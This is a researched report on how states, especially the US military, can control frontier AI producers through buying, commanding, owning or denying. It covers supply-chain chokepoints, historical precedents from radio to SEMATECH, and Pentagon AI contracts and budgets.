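# Military control of frontier AI supply chains and the companies in them

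## What does military control of AI producers mean, and where can a state take hold?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Private companies train nearly all of them. These developers, also called laboratories, buy or rent computing power from other companies, which in turn buy chips from their own suppliers. The supply chain extends back to the makers of chipmaking machines. Armed forces now want assured use of the models, but they own very little of the supply chain that produces them.

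A military controls an AI producer to the extent that it can decide, in place of the company, what to build, whom to serve first, what customers may do with the product, and whether to sell at all. It controls little beyond its own use of a model if it buys on the supplier's standard terms, and much more if it can compel delivery over the supplier's objection. A state may also have strong control while its armed forces have hardly any, because a trade or finance ministry holds the power and uses it for its own purposes.

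### The chain, link by link

| Link | What it supplies | Leading firms and their home states |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that print and etch circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands); Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Fabrication | Factories that turn designs into chips | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel (US); SMIC (China) |
| Memory | Fast memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) |
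| Chip design | The layout of the AI processor | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) |
| Data centres and power | Buildings, electricity and installed chips | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle (US) |
| Model developers | The trained model | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI (US); DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (China) |
| Skilled staff | The knowledge of how to do all this | No firm or state owns this link |

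Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits. The finest circuits need extreme-ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines that use it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that China's inability to make or import crucial lithography equipment has severely hampered its efforts to produce its own AI chips.

Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all send the designs of their main AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC, whose most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan. The three memory makers in the table produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. A forecast for Huawei in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, shows how much this memory matters. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than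 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

That same 4% measures the gap in chip design between the leading American firm and the leading Chinese one. Other governments mostly buy American chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds Nvidia processors in 45% of the government-backed AI infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks around the world. Nvidia, in turn, depends on a few customers. Its top four or five brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

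Those customers are largely the "hyperscalers", the companies with the biggest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The pace of further building depends on electricity. The record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This growth brings grid operators and local permit offices into a supply chain that used to run between technology firms.

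American companies have a large lead in AI development, and their only serious competitors are Chinese. Pilz and colleagues report that American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable models on record in early 2025, and trained 18 of the 25 that took the most computing power. According to CNAS, companies from the two countries developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. France's Mistral is the best-known developer from elsewhere, though its models don't quite rank at the top.

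Skilled staff are hard to hold by the usual means because they can leave. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in 2025 alone. The figure counts arrivals and leaves out people already there, so it is better evidence of where the supply of skilled staff is weakening than of who holds it.

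### Who owns the computing power, and who uses it

Ownership of the largest AI supercomputers has shifted from governments to companies. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory, with hardware worth about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, on which Elon Musk's company xAI had spent an estimated $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues gathered data on some 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and mixed owners held the rest. The sample covers only 10–20% of world capacity, but Pilz and colleagues suspect that it understates the shift, because companies publish less about their machines than public bodies do. In the newer count of chip owners, five private companies account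 for 71% of the total and smaller companies hold more, which leaves little room for the public share to have recovered.

Each country's share depends on whether one counts by location or by owner. By location, Pilz and colleagues estimate that the United States had 75% of performance and China 15% in March 2025. The often-repeated statement that the two countries hold 90% of frontier computing power rests on these numbers. By owner, Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Both measures matter here because a government needs a data centre on its own soil to requisition or inspect it, but needs the owner within reach of its courts to act through company law or licences.

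In China, the owner may be the state. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that its "China" category covers companies based in the country, whether or not the government owns them. But Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports that state-owned enterprises and technology firms lead the computing centres that more than 30 Chinese cities are developing.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch measures capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the former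 xAI. Together that is about 6 million, against a world total that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at around 20 million. So perhaps 70% of the world's AI computing power is used outside these five laboratories, including by smaller developers, advertising systems and ordinary cloud customers. In an emergency, a government could find a great deal of capacity without taking any from these laboratories. It could also stop a laboratory that rents its hardware by giving orders to the cloud companies that supply it.

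The five American laboratories all belong to private investors. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are part of listed companies. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Microsoft is widely reported to have invested $13 billion in OpenAI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) traces DeepSeek to the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer and the developer Zhipu to Tsinghua University.

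### Four channels of control

A state can work on any of these links by buying, commanding, owning or denying.

**Buying** from a company gives a government the influence of a customer, including the threat to leave. In early 2026, for example, the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. The threat is stronger when the government provides a larger share of the supplier's income. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so losing a contract of a few hundred million dollars would have a limited direct effect on its income, though it may frighten other customers.

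**Commanding** means giving a company a legal order that it may not refuse. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for instance, the US president can require a firm to fill a defence order before other customers' orders. Command works best for things a company already makes in quantity. Its effect is less clear when the state wants researchers to invent something.

**Owning** ranges from a minority stake to full public ownership, as with the Chinese state enterprises that run computing centres. It is the most familiar channel and, for the leading developers, by far the most expensive.

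**Denying** means forbidding a company to sell, or a customer to buy. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A prohibition requires few resources from the state and takes effect in days, but it cannot make a company produce what armed forces need.

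### Why control and ownership come apart

Anthropic's listing shows that a large shareholder can have little control over a company. At the offer price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Yet the seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and a trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. A government that bought ordinary shares could not outvote the founders or the trust. A compulsory purchase would strain even the US budget, since the offer price valued the company's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion. The buyer would also take on about $895 billion in commitments for computing power and infrastructure, and would still have to rent most of its chips from Amazon and Google.

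The Commerce Department, by contrast, owned nothing and paid nothing in June 2026, and it still decided who could use the company's best products.

"Soft nationalisation" is a name for this second route, in which the state gains control over private developers through many separate measures without taking ownership. The measures can start with reports on large training runs and inspectors inside the laboratory, and go on to licences for training, approval of customers, government seats on the board and a say in the choice of executives. The argument for expecting this course in the United States is that a full takeover would provoke shareholders and courts, and might damage the private competition that American officials credit for their country's lead. On this view, a government has little reason to nationalise companies outright if several lighter measures meet the security concern, but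 it could still do so as a last resort.

The idea fits events since 2024 better than the picture of a single "Manhattan Project for AI" does, but it is broad enough to cover almost any government measure. Food safety rules also restrict what private companies may sell, and nobody calls them nationalisation of any kind. Separate measures do not necessarily amount to control when combined. For example, an inspector who may read everything but has no power to stop anything gains information but does not control the company. A better test is to ask which company decision each measure settles and which official can invoke it.

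### Chokepoints

A state's ability to deny others access depends on its position in a network. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this mechanism in 2019 and called it "weaponized interdependence". Global economic networks tend to have hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples were financial messaging and the infrastructure of the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the scheme to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them, and they interpret the June 2026 order as an example of the chokepoint effect.

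A concentrated supplier gives a state a chokepoint only if the state has legal authority over the firm and customers lack a substitute. ASML's customers have almost no substitute, but the company is Dutch, so the United States needs Dutch cooperation or an American component to which US law applies. The United States has legal authority over Nvidia, but Nvidia's customers have partial substitutes. After official exports of Nvidia chips to China paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, according to Epoch AI's figures, though it supplied only small quantities.

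Every use of a chokepoint also gives customers a reason to find a way round it. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and kept the ability to withhold it in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, each built or revived a system of their own, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect duplication in AI too. The spending would have to be repeated more often there, because a frontier model falls behind within months and its replacement needs more chips, while a navigation system stays useful for many years once in orbit.

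Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, are a cheaper way to reduce this dependence. Grogan argues in a polemical paper that a government holding the weights can use the model on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. This is true of a model it has already downloaded, but the developer may decide not to release the next one, and suppliers can still withhold processors. CNAS similarly argues that a country that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips, which shifts its dependence from cloud services to hardware. No country, including the United States, controls the whole supply chain.

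The panopticon effect has had less attention but may matter as much to a military planner, because a ministry that does not know where the chips are will have trouble commanding them. Governments lost track of the largest machines as companies took them over. Pilz and colleagues suggest that states could require firms to report their biggest systems and total capacity.

### Which part of the state, and who has hold of whom

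The government bodies that deal with AI answer to different ministers and have different aims, such as market share for exporters, early warning of attacks, a return on public money, and a domestic industry. The department that issued the June 2026 order runs trade policy. The Department of Energy, also civilian, owned the leading machine in 2019. The Treasury chairs the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reports on how far public models can get through simulated attacks. This work gives it expert knowledge but no power to direct developers. South Korea's science ministry funds a national model through a consortium led by a telephone company. A defence ministry that wants priority access to a model may therefore face opposition from its own government's export office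 or competition authority.

The term "state capture" can add to the confusion because it has two opposite meanings. It can mean that a state gains control over an industry, as the four channels describe. In political science, it usually means that firms gain control over a state and shape its laws and spending to their advantage. Both can happen at once. For example, a government that buys shares in a developer gains a say in the company, but also a financial reason not to regulate it strictly.

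Dependence on a few suppliers has the same effect. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together put $26 billion into Anthropic when it listed, so several of its suppliers are now part-owners and would be hurt if it failed. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier laboratories commercially fragile, because the laboratories depend on continued market confidence to fund investment far ahead of earnings. If a laboratory ran short of money after an army had built its planning around the company's models, the defence ministry would have strong reasons to argue for a rescue, and the company would have strong reasons to point out the army's dependence.

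## When have states bought, directed or owned military technology in the past?

American armed forces have depended on private producers for a new technology several times since the First World War, and the US government handled that dependence differently each time. In 1919 the Navy persuaded General Electric to found a radio company. During the Second World War federal agencies built factories, leased them to firms and sometimes seized firms, while the Army ran the atomic bomb project as a state enterprise. In the 1960s missile and space programmes bought early microchips at high prices, and from 1987 the Pentagon shared the cost of a research consortium with chipmakers. Five famous cases from one country cannot prove a rule, but they differ enough to suggest when buying was enough and when the government went further.

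### Radio: a company founded at the Navy's request

The US government took over all American wireless stations after it entered the First World War in April 1917. According to the FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941), this broke a deadlock over patents. Firms working for the government could use each other's inventions freely, and a patent owner's only recourse was to claim damages from the United States afterwards.

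The deadlock would return when the war ended. The Navy also worried about the British Marconi company, which controlled the firm that carried nearly all commercial wireless traffic in the United States. In early 1919 Marconi offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time, and wanted exclusive use of the technology.

The Navy stopped the sale without any legal order. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's directors in April 1919 and appealed to their patriotism. The directors gave up the sale, although the firm had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and had no other buyer. The two officers then helped to plan a new American company, and a draft charter committed the Navy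 to ask Congress to grant the company a monopoly. The Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, would not sign at once. He preferred government ownership of radio but doubted that Congress would accept it, and he disliked the look of a private monopoly. General Electric went ahead without him, bought out the British shareholders, and incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in Delaware that October.

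RCA was a private company, but only US citizens could be directors or officers, and foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20% of the shares. At the board's invitation, President Wilson approved a naval officer, Bullard, to present the government's views at board meetings. Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings, but the invitation gave him no power to overrule the directors.

Within about a year Hooper was complaining to RCA's chairman. The company refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival ship-radio operators, and its staff had begun to tell the Navy what equipment it could have. RCA also declined to exchange patent licences with the government. Meanwhile its business was moving to civilian customers. As households bought radio sets, its equipment sales rose from about $1.5 million in 1921 to $50 million in 1924, according to the FCC. Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported that the Federal Trade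 Commission had found RCA to have a virtual monopoly. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case, which ended in 1932 with a decree that made General Electric and Westinghouse give up their shares in RCA. The Navy had got what it first wanted, an American company in place of a British one, but it had little say in what that company did next. Civilian agencies eventually acted against the monopoly.

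### War production: public factories, private operators

The historian Gerald White puts spending on industrial facilities in the Second World War at about $25 billion, of which the government financed two-thirds directly. In 1917–19, the government had financed only about a tenth of the $6 billion spent on such facilities.

The US government paid for new war factories because private firms would not. American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* says that in 1940 the aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright turned down a federal loan for the full cost of a new engine plant, at 3% interest. Military orders might have stopped long before the plant paid for itself, and the loan terms would have raised the firm's recorded profits at a time when the law capped them. The head of Bethlehem Steel likewise refused to spend his stockholders' money on facilities that would have no commercial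 value after the war.

Government lawyers got round this by changing who owned the factories. The Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of a civilian federal lender, paid for factories and kept the title to them. Private firms leased and ran them, with an option to buy them after the war. The state took the risk that a factory would be worthless in peacetime, leaving the firm with the risk of running it badly. The War Department, the Navy and the civilian War Production Board proposed most of the projects, and the corporation often approved the money within a day. It financed about 2,300 facilities worth $9.2 billion, a little over a third of White's total. By the end of the war it owned 10–12% of the country's industrial capacity.

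Even when the government owned factories, it depended on firms that knew how to run them. Alcoa had made all the raw aluminium ever produced in the United States. When aircraft production needed far more aluminium, Jesse Jones, the civilian official who controlled the lending, negotiated personally with Alcoa's chairman. Under the proposed terms, Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of new capacity and set the price of the ore. The dispute over this deal delayed the work by months, and less than a tenth of the new capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. After the war, the government's ownership of aluminium plants allowed it to end Alcoa's monopoly by selling most of them to two newer producers, Reynolds and Kaiser.

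The government also used force. According to WestExec, it seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times during the war. Duncan (2017), in a review of *Destructive Creation*, the historian Mark Wilson's study of wartime business, lists other grounds too, such as poor performance and refusal to follow union membership rules. The best-known target was Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order company. Lawfare notes that the attorney general justified the seizure of April 1944 partly by pointing to a division that made aircraft parts. President Roosevelt gave the job to the commerce secretary, and turned to the secretary of war only for a second, wider seizure in December. Such seizures changed who managed a firm for a time, but the owners kept their title. (In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.)

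Wilson describes business and government in these years as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". Duncan accepts much of the evidence but thinks Wilson understates how much large firms gained, since business leaders headed several of the new agencies and the biggest companies held most of the main contracts. Both readings fit the Alcoa episode, in which the government bargained from a weak position despite its emergency powers.

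### The Manhattan Project: one customer, one owner

The atomic bomb project used the same division of labour but allowed no market. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it from 1942 and spent about $2 billion. The government owned the plants, the laboratories and everything they made, while private firms and universities did most of the work under contract. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It had reason to be careful about profit because critics had called it and other suppliers "merchants of death" after the First World War.

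State ownership of nuclear weapons production met little resistance because private owners had little to gain from it. The state was the only possible buyer of bombs, the enrichment plants had no other use at the time, and secrecy ruled out raising money from investors. State control was also practical because the physical bottleneck was enriched uranium and plutonium, which came from a few enormous sites that an army could guard.

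Military control ended soon after the war, but public ownership continued. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the atomic bomb project's plants and materials from the armed forces to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission took over in January 1947, within eighteen months of the bomb's first use. Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.

### Integrated circuits: high prices for a product nobody else wanted

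The chip industry grew out of the transistor. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented it in 1947 without military funding. The laboratory's managers feared that the armed forces would classify the device and so prevent civilian sales. *Anteing Up*, Slomovic's (1988) history of government's part in the industry, reports that they told the military only a week before the public announcement. The economist David Mowery adds in *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* that they held a private demonstration partly to find out whether the services would demand secrecy, which they did not.

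During the 1950s, each US military service paid for its own method of shrinking electronics. The Army alone spent $26 million on one such programme. The integrated circuit, which puts many components on a single piece of semiconductor, was not one of these methods. Jack Kilby built the first one in 1958 at Texas Instruments, with the company's own money. The Air Force then gave the firm a $1.15 million contract to develop the idea. Mowery compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize, because the government described what it needed and would pay well for it, and firms chose how to make it.

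Private buyers were slow to follow. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its new 360 series of computers. Two public decisions brought them into volume production. In 1962 the space agency NASA chose them for the prototype guidance computer of its Apollo spacecraft, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of the Minuteman II missile. The economist John Tilton compiled the figures that followed, which Slomovic reproduces:

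| Year | Federal share | Federal purchases ($ million) | Total US shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% (estimate) | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% (estimate) | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% (estimate) | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

The series covers NASA, the civilian aviation authority and other federal buyers as well as the military, so it overstates the military share, which it is often taken to measure. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put military sales at about 65% in 1964. Federal spending kept rising throughout, but its share fell because civilian demand grew much faster.

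The specifications in missile and space orders determined the quality of early chips. A guidance computer had to survive heat, radiation and vibration, and it contained so many components that even a low failure rate in each would disable the whole computer. The orders also brought prices down. The government accepted high prices for the first units and paid as work progressed, which gave firms a reason to build production lines and the cash to run them. Costs then fell as firms gained experience. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that they fell 20–30% each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would reduce the cost of a chip to between 3% and 11% of its original level. By 1965, according to Electronics World, industrial buyers could pay a dollar for the sort of circuit that had once cost more than $100.

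The military also shaped the industry's structure. It required a second source for each chip, a rival firm able to make an identical part, so companies had to share designs and know-how. It also bought from newcomers. In 1959 new firms received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of sales. The other great influence was a civilian one, a 1956 antitrust settlement that led AT&T to license its semiconductor patents cheaply to anyone.

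The firms owned their factories and products throughout, and the government's influence shrank with its share of sales. By 1978, according to Mowery, the government bought 10% of integrated circuits. By then, commercial chipmakers had lost interest in the small orders, special tests and long supply guarantees that weapons required. In 1979 the Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to recover its lead, and the programme's cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The contractors delivered working chips, but by 1988 only one system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving them.

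### SEMATECH: a subsidy with little command

By the late 1980s Japanese firms were taking a growing share of the chip market, and American manufacturers asked the US government for help. Part of the government's response was SEMATECH, a consortium founded in 1987 and based in Austin, Texas. Slomovic reports that under the original terms, fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, together paid $150 million a year, and the government added $100 million through the defence budget. The members worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment, but each made and sold its own chips.

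The Pentagon therefore paid 40% of the bill for an industry in which it was a minor customer. Companies worried that the government would try to direct the research because it had put in so much money, while officials worried that the results would not meet military specifications.

Federal funding ended in 1996, after the consortium decided it no longer needed the money, and the members carried on at their own expense. American chipmakers had recovered market share by then, but it is hard to say how much the consortium contributed, because a 1986 trade agreement with Japan and the growth of the personal computer market also helped them. Public money supported a domestic industry that the armed forces needed, but it did not give the armed forces the right to decide what that industry made.

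### Which conditions went with which method

| Case | Military share of demand | Private market | Urgency | Who owned the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA, from 1919 | High in wartime, then falling; no exact figure | Yes, and soon very large | Moderate; fear of British control | Private shareholders |
| War production, 1940–45 | Most of the output of the new plants | Yes for most firms, but not for the extra capacity | Extreme | The state for plants it financed, many of which it later sold; private owners for the rest |
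| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | All | None | Extreme | The state |
| Integrated circuits, 1962–68 | All federal buyers: 100%, falling to 37% | None at first; the larger part by 1967 | High; missile and space races | Private firms |
| SEMATECH, 1987–96 | About a tenth or less | Very large | Moderate; Japanese competition | The consortium and its members |

Being the dominant customer did not by itself lead states to take ownership. The US government bought every integrated circuit in 1962 but owned none of the factories. Firms were willing to invest because they expected civilian sales later, and Texas Instruments was aiming for the commercial market from the start. The government took ownership where private investors expected no such sales, as with bomb plants and surplus aircraft factories.

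The government's power to give companies orders depended mainly on war. Montgomery Ward had plenty of civilian customers and could finance itself, but neither protected it from seizure. Without a war, the Navy in 1919 and the Pentagon in 1987 had to rely on persuasion and money, and the companies kept the important decisions. Even in wartime, seizure worked best for keeping an existing business running. The government preferred to pay for new capacity and relied on willing people to develop new inventions.

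### How far the comparison with AI holds

Defence agencies funded university research on AI for decades, but private investors financed the large models, and civilian customers bought frontier AI in quantity before armed forces placed large orders. Neither the atomic bomb nor the integrated circuit began this way. The steel and aluminium companies of 1940 had private capital and civilian customers, but no one in the private sector would pay for the extra factories that the War Department wanted, so the state became the owner. AI developers have no comparable funding gap at present, because investors and cloud companies have been willing to fund their expansion.

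The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a state-run AI project, is an especially poor guide to funding one. It cost $2 billion, or roughly $35–40 billion in 2026 prices. Anthropic alone has committed more than that to computing power and infrastructure, and it expects customers to cover the cost. A government that took over an AI laboratory and closed it to the public would have to replace that income. The Manhattan Project also had a definite end point, a working weapon, whereas today's leading AI model will be behind within months.

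Skilled staff are another difference, though a less certain one. jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that AI development has no settled recipe and depends on a few researchers who can easily afford to leave. Under compulsion, the argument goes, the best would leave, and the state would control a company that had fallen behind. This is a thought experiment, and history only partly supports it. The atomic bomb also depended on a few scientists with rare knowledge, and most of them stayed because they believed Germany might build one first. Whether AI researchers would stay probably depends on whether they shared the government's view of the emergency.

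The best reply to all these objections is that secrecy and urgency could override them. The wireless companies of 1917 had private owners and paying customers, and the government took their stations anyway. The military could have tried to classify the transistor, and Bell's managers plainly thought it might. A government that saw a model as a decisive weapon, or feared an enemy was about to build one, might accept enormous costs and worry about revenue later.

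The reply is persuasive about the start of an emergency but weaker about what follows. Congress ordered the return of the wartime telephone and telegraph systems in July 1919, and the radio stations were returned the next March, although Daniels had wanted to keep them. Nuclear technology stayed under government control for longer, but it had no existing owners or customers to demand it back.

Secrecy also has drawbacks when a civilian industry is working on the same problem. The Pentagon restricted commercial use of its high-speed chips in the 1980s so that the Soviet Union could not copy them. According to Slomovic, some chipmakers stayed out of the programme for fear of such rules, and the contractors that joined, which had invested about $300 million of their own money, pressed for permission to sell to civilians. Intel, which had refused to join from the beginning, was about to release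 a commercial processor with more than a million transistors. A government that wanted to keep a secret AI model ahead of the market would also have to restrict the laboratories outside its project.

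## How much frontier AI do armed forces buy, and what leverage does that give them?

The US armed forces buy a tiny fraction of what AI developers sell, whereas the US government once bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made. The Pentagon's best-known agreements with these developers have ceilings of $200 million each, and public records for two of the agreements show commitments of only about $2 million. The Pentagon has more influence over the developers than a customer of that size normally would, mainly because it can also tell other companies which AI models they may use in their work for it.

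### The agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon did not name the missions, though it had said it wanted AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and similar work.

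OpenAI and Anthropic signed "prototype other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding agreements for research and prototypes that are exempt from some of the rules for ordinary contracts. Federal records show, for example, that both companies are exempt from the government's cost accounting standards. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move from a small agreement to a large production contract without holding a new competition.

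The Pentagon may pay up to an agreement's ceiling, but it commits only the money it "obligates". The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) values OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, of which $1,999,998, or 1%, was obligated at signing. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, still listed $2.0 million as obligated on 31 March 2026, although the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement to June 2027. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same $1,999,998 for Anthropic as of August 2025. A separate agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, for training on an AI platform, committed more than either, with all of its $3.5 million obligated, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

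These records probably understate what the Pentagon spends on frontier models, because they may leave out classified orders and because the armed forces also use the models through other companies' products. Goodwin (2026), a law firm's briefing, says that until the end of February 2026 the Pentagon and other security agencies used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Much of the classified use went through Maven, a military data platform from the software company Palantir, according to TechSpot. Payments to Palantir for Maven do not appear as payments to Anthropic.

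### Eight companies on the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some early reports list seven because Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). OpenAI and SpaceX supply their own models, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide hosting, and Google can do both.

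The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that the Pentagon may put the products to "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its grades for systems that hold classified information, but gives no prices. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon for the full contracts, and whether it had offered any of the eight companies terms that it had refused Anthropic. Warren complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that Congress knew almost nothing about the contracts' terms beyond the phrase about lawful use.

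User numbers are easier to find than prices. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, in its first five months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini. The user count shows that the department has come to rely on commercial models for office work, but it doesn't measure how much staff use them or what the suppliers earn.

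### The AI budget and the cloud companies' spending

The Pentagon's AI budget is far larger than its known agreements with developers, but much of it is for drones and vessels. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones and about $2.4 billion for vessels on and under the water, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). That left roughly $1.6 billion for everything else.

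The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is much bigger. MeriTalk puts AI and joint command and control at $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a plan to buy AI supercomputers and modernise the infrastructure that powers them. This sum probably overlaps with the $46 billion, so adding them could count the same money twice. DefenseScoop (2026) reports another $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics under attack.

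Congress had approved none of this by mid-November 2026. The administration wanted $1.5 trillion for defence, including $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that analysts think reconciliation is probably no longer viable, because Democrats won both houses in November. All of the $4.2 billion requested for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" depends on it, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

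Even the full request would be small beside private investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. The $58.5 billion request is about 8% of that, and the $30 billion for supercomputers equals about fifteen days of the four companies' planned spending. The comparison is rough, since the companies also build warehouses and offices, and the Pentagon's category includes command systems. But it shows that the Pentagon cannot set the pace of data-centre construction with its own money the way it did with aircraft factories in 1940.

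The request would matter more to a single developer. The $46 billion "arsenal" is nearly as large as Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. If one laboratory received a tenth of it in a year, the Pentagon would become an important customer. But the supercomputer plan suggests that a large part would go to hardware suppliers.

### What $200 million is worth to a developer

Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $47 billion in May 2026. Multiplying its actual revenue for the third quarter of 2026 by four gives about $68 billion. The table compares the Pentagon agreement with each figure.

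| Anthropic's annualised revenue | Full $200 million in one year | $100 million a year for two years | $2 million obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion (end of 2025) | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| $47 billion (May 2026) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.003% |

The usual figure, which falls from about 2% to 0.4%, is based on the Pentagon spending the agreement's full ceiling in a single year. It is therefore close to an upper limit for this agreement, but not for all sales to the armed forces, including those made through Palantir or a cloud company.

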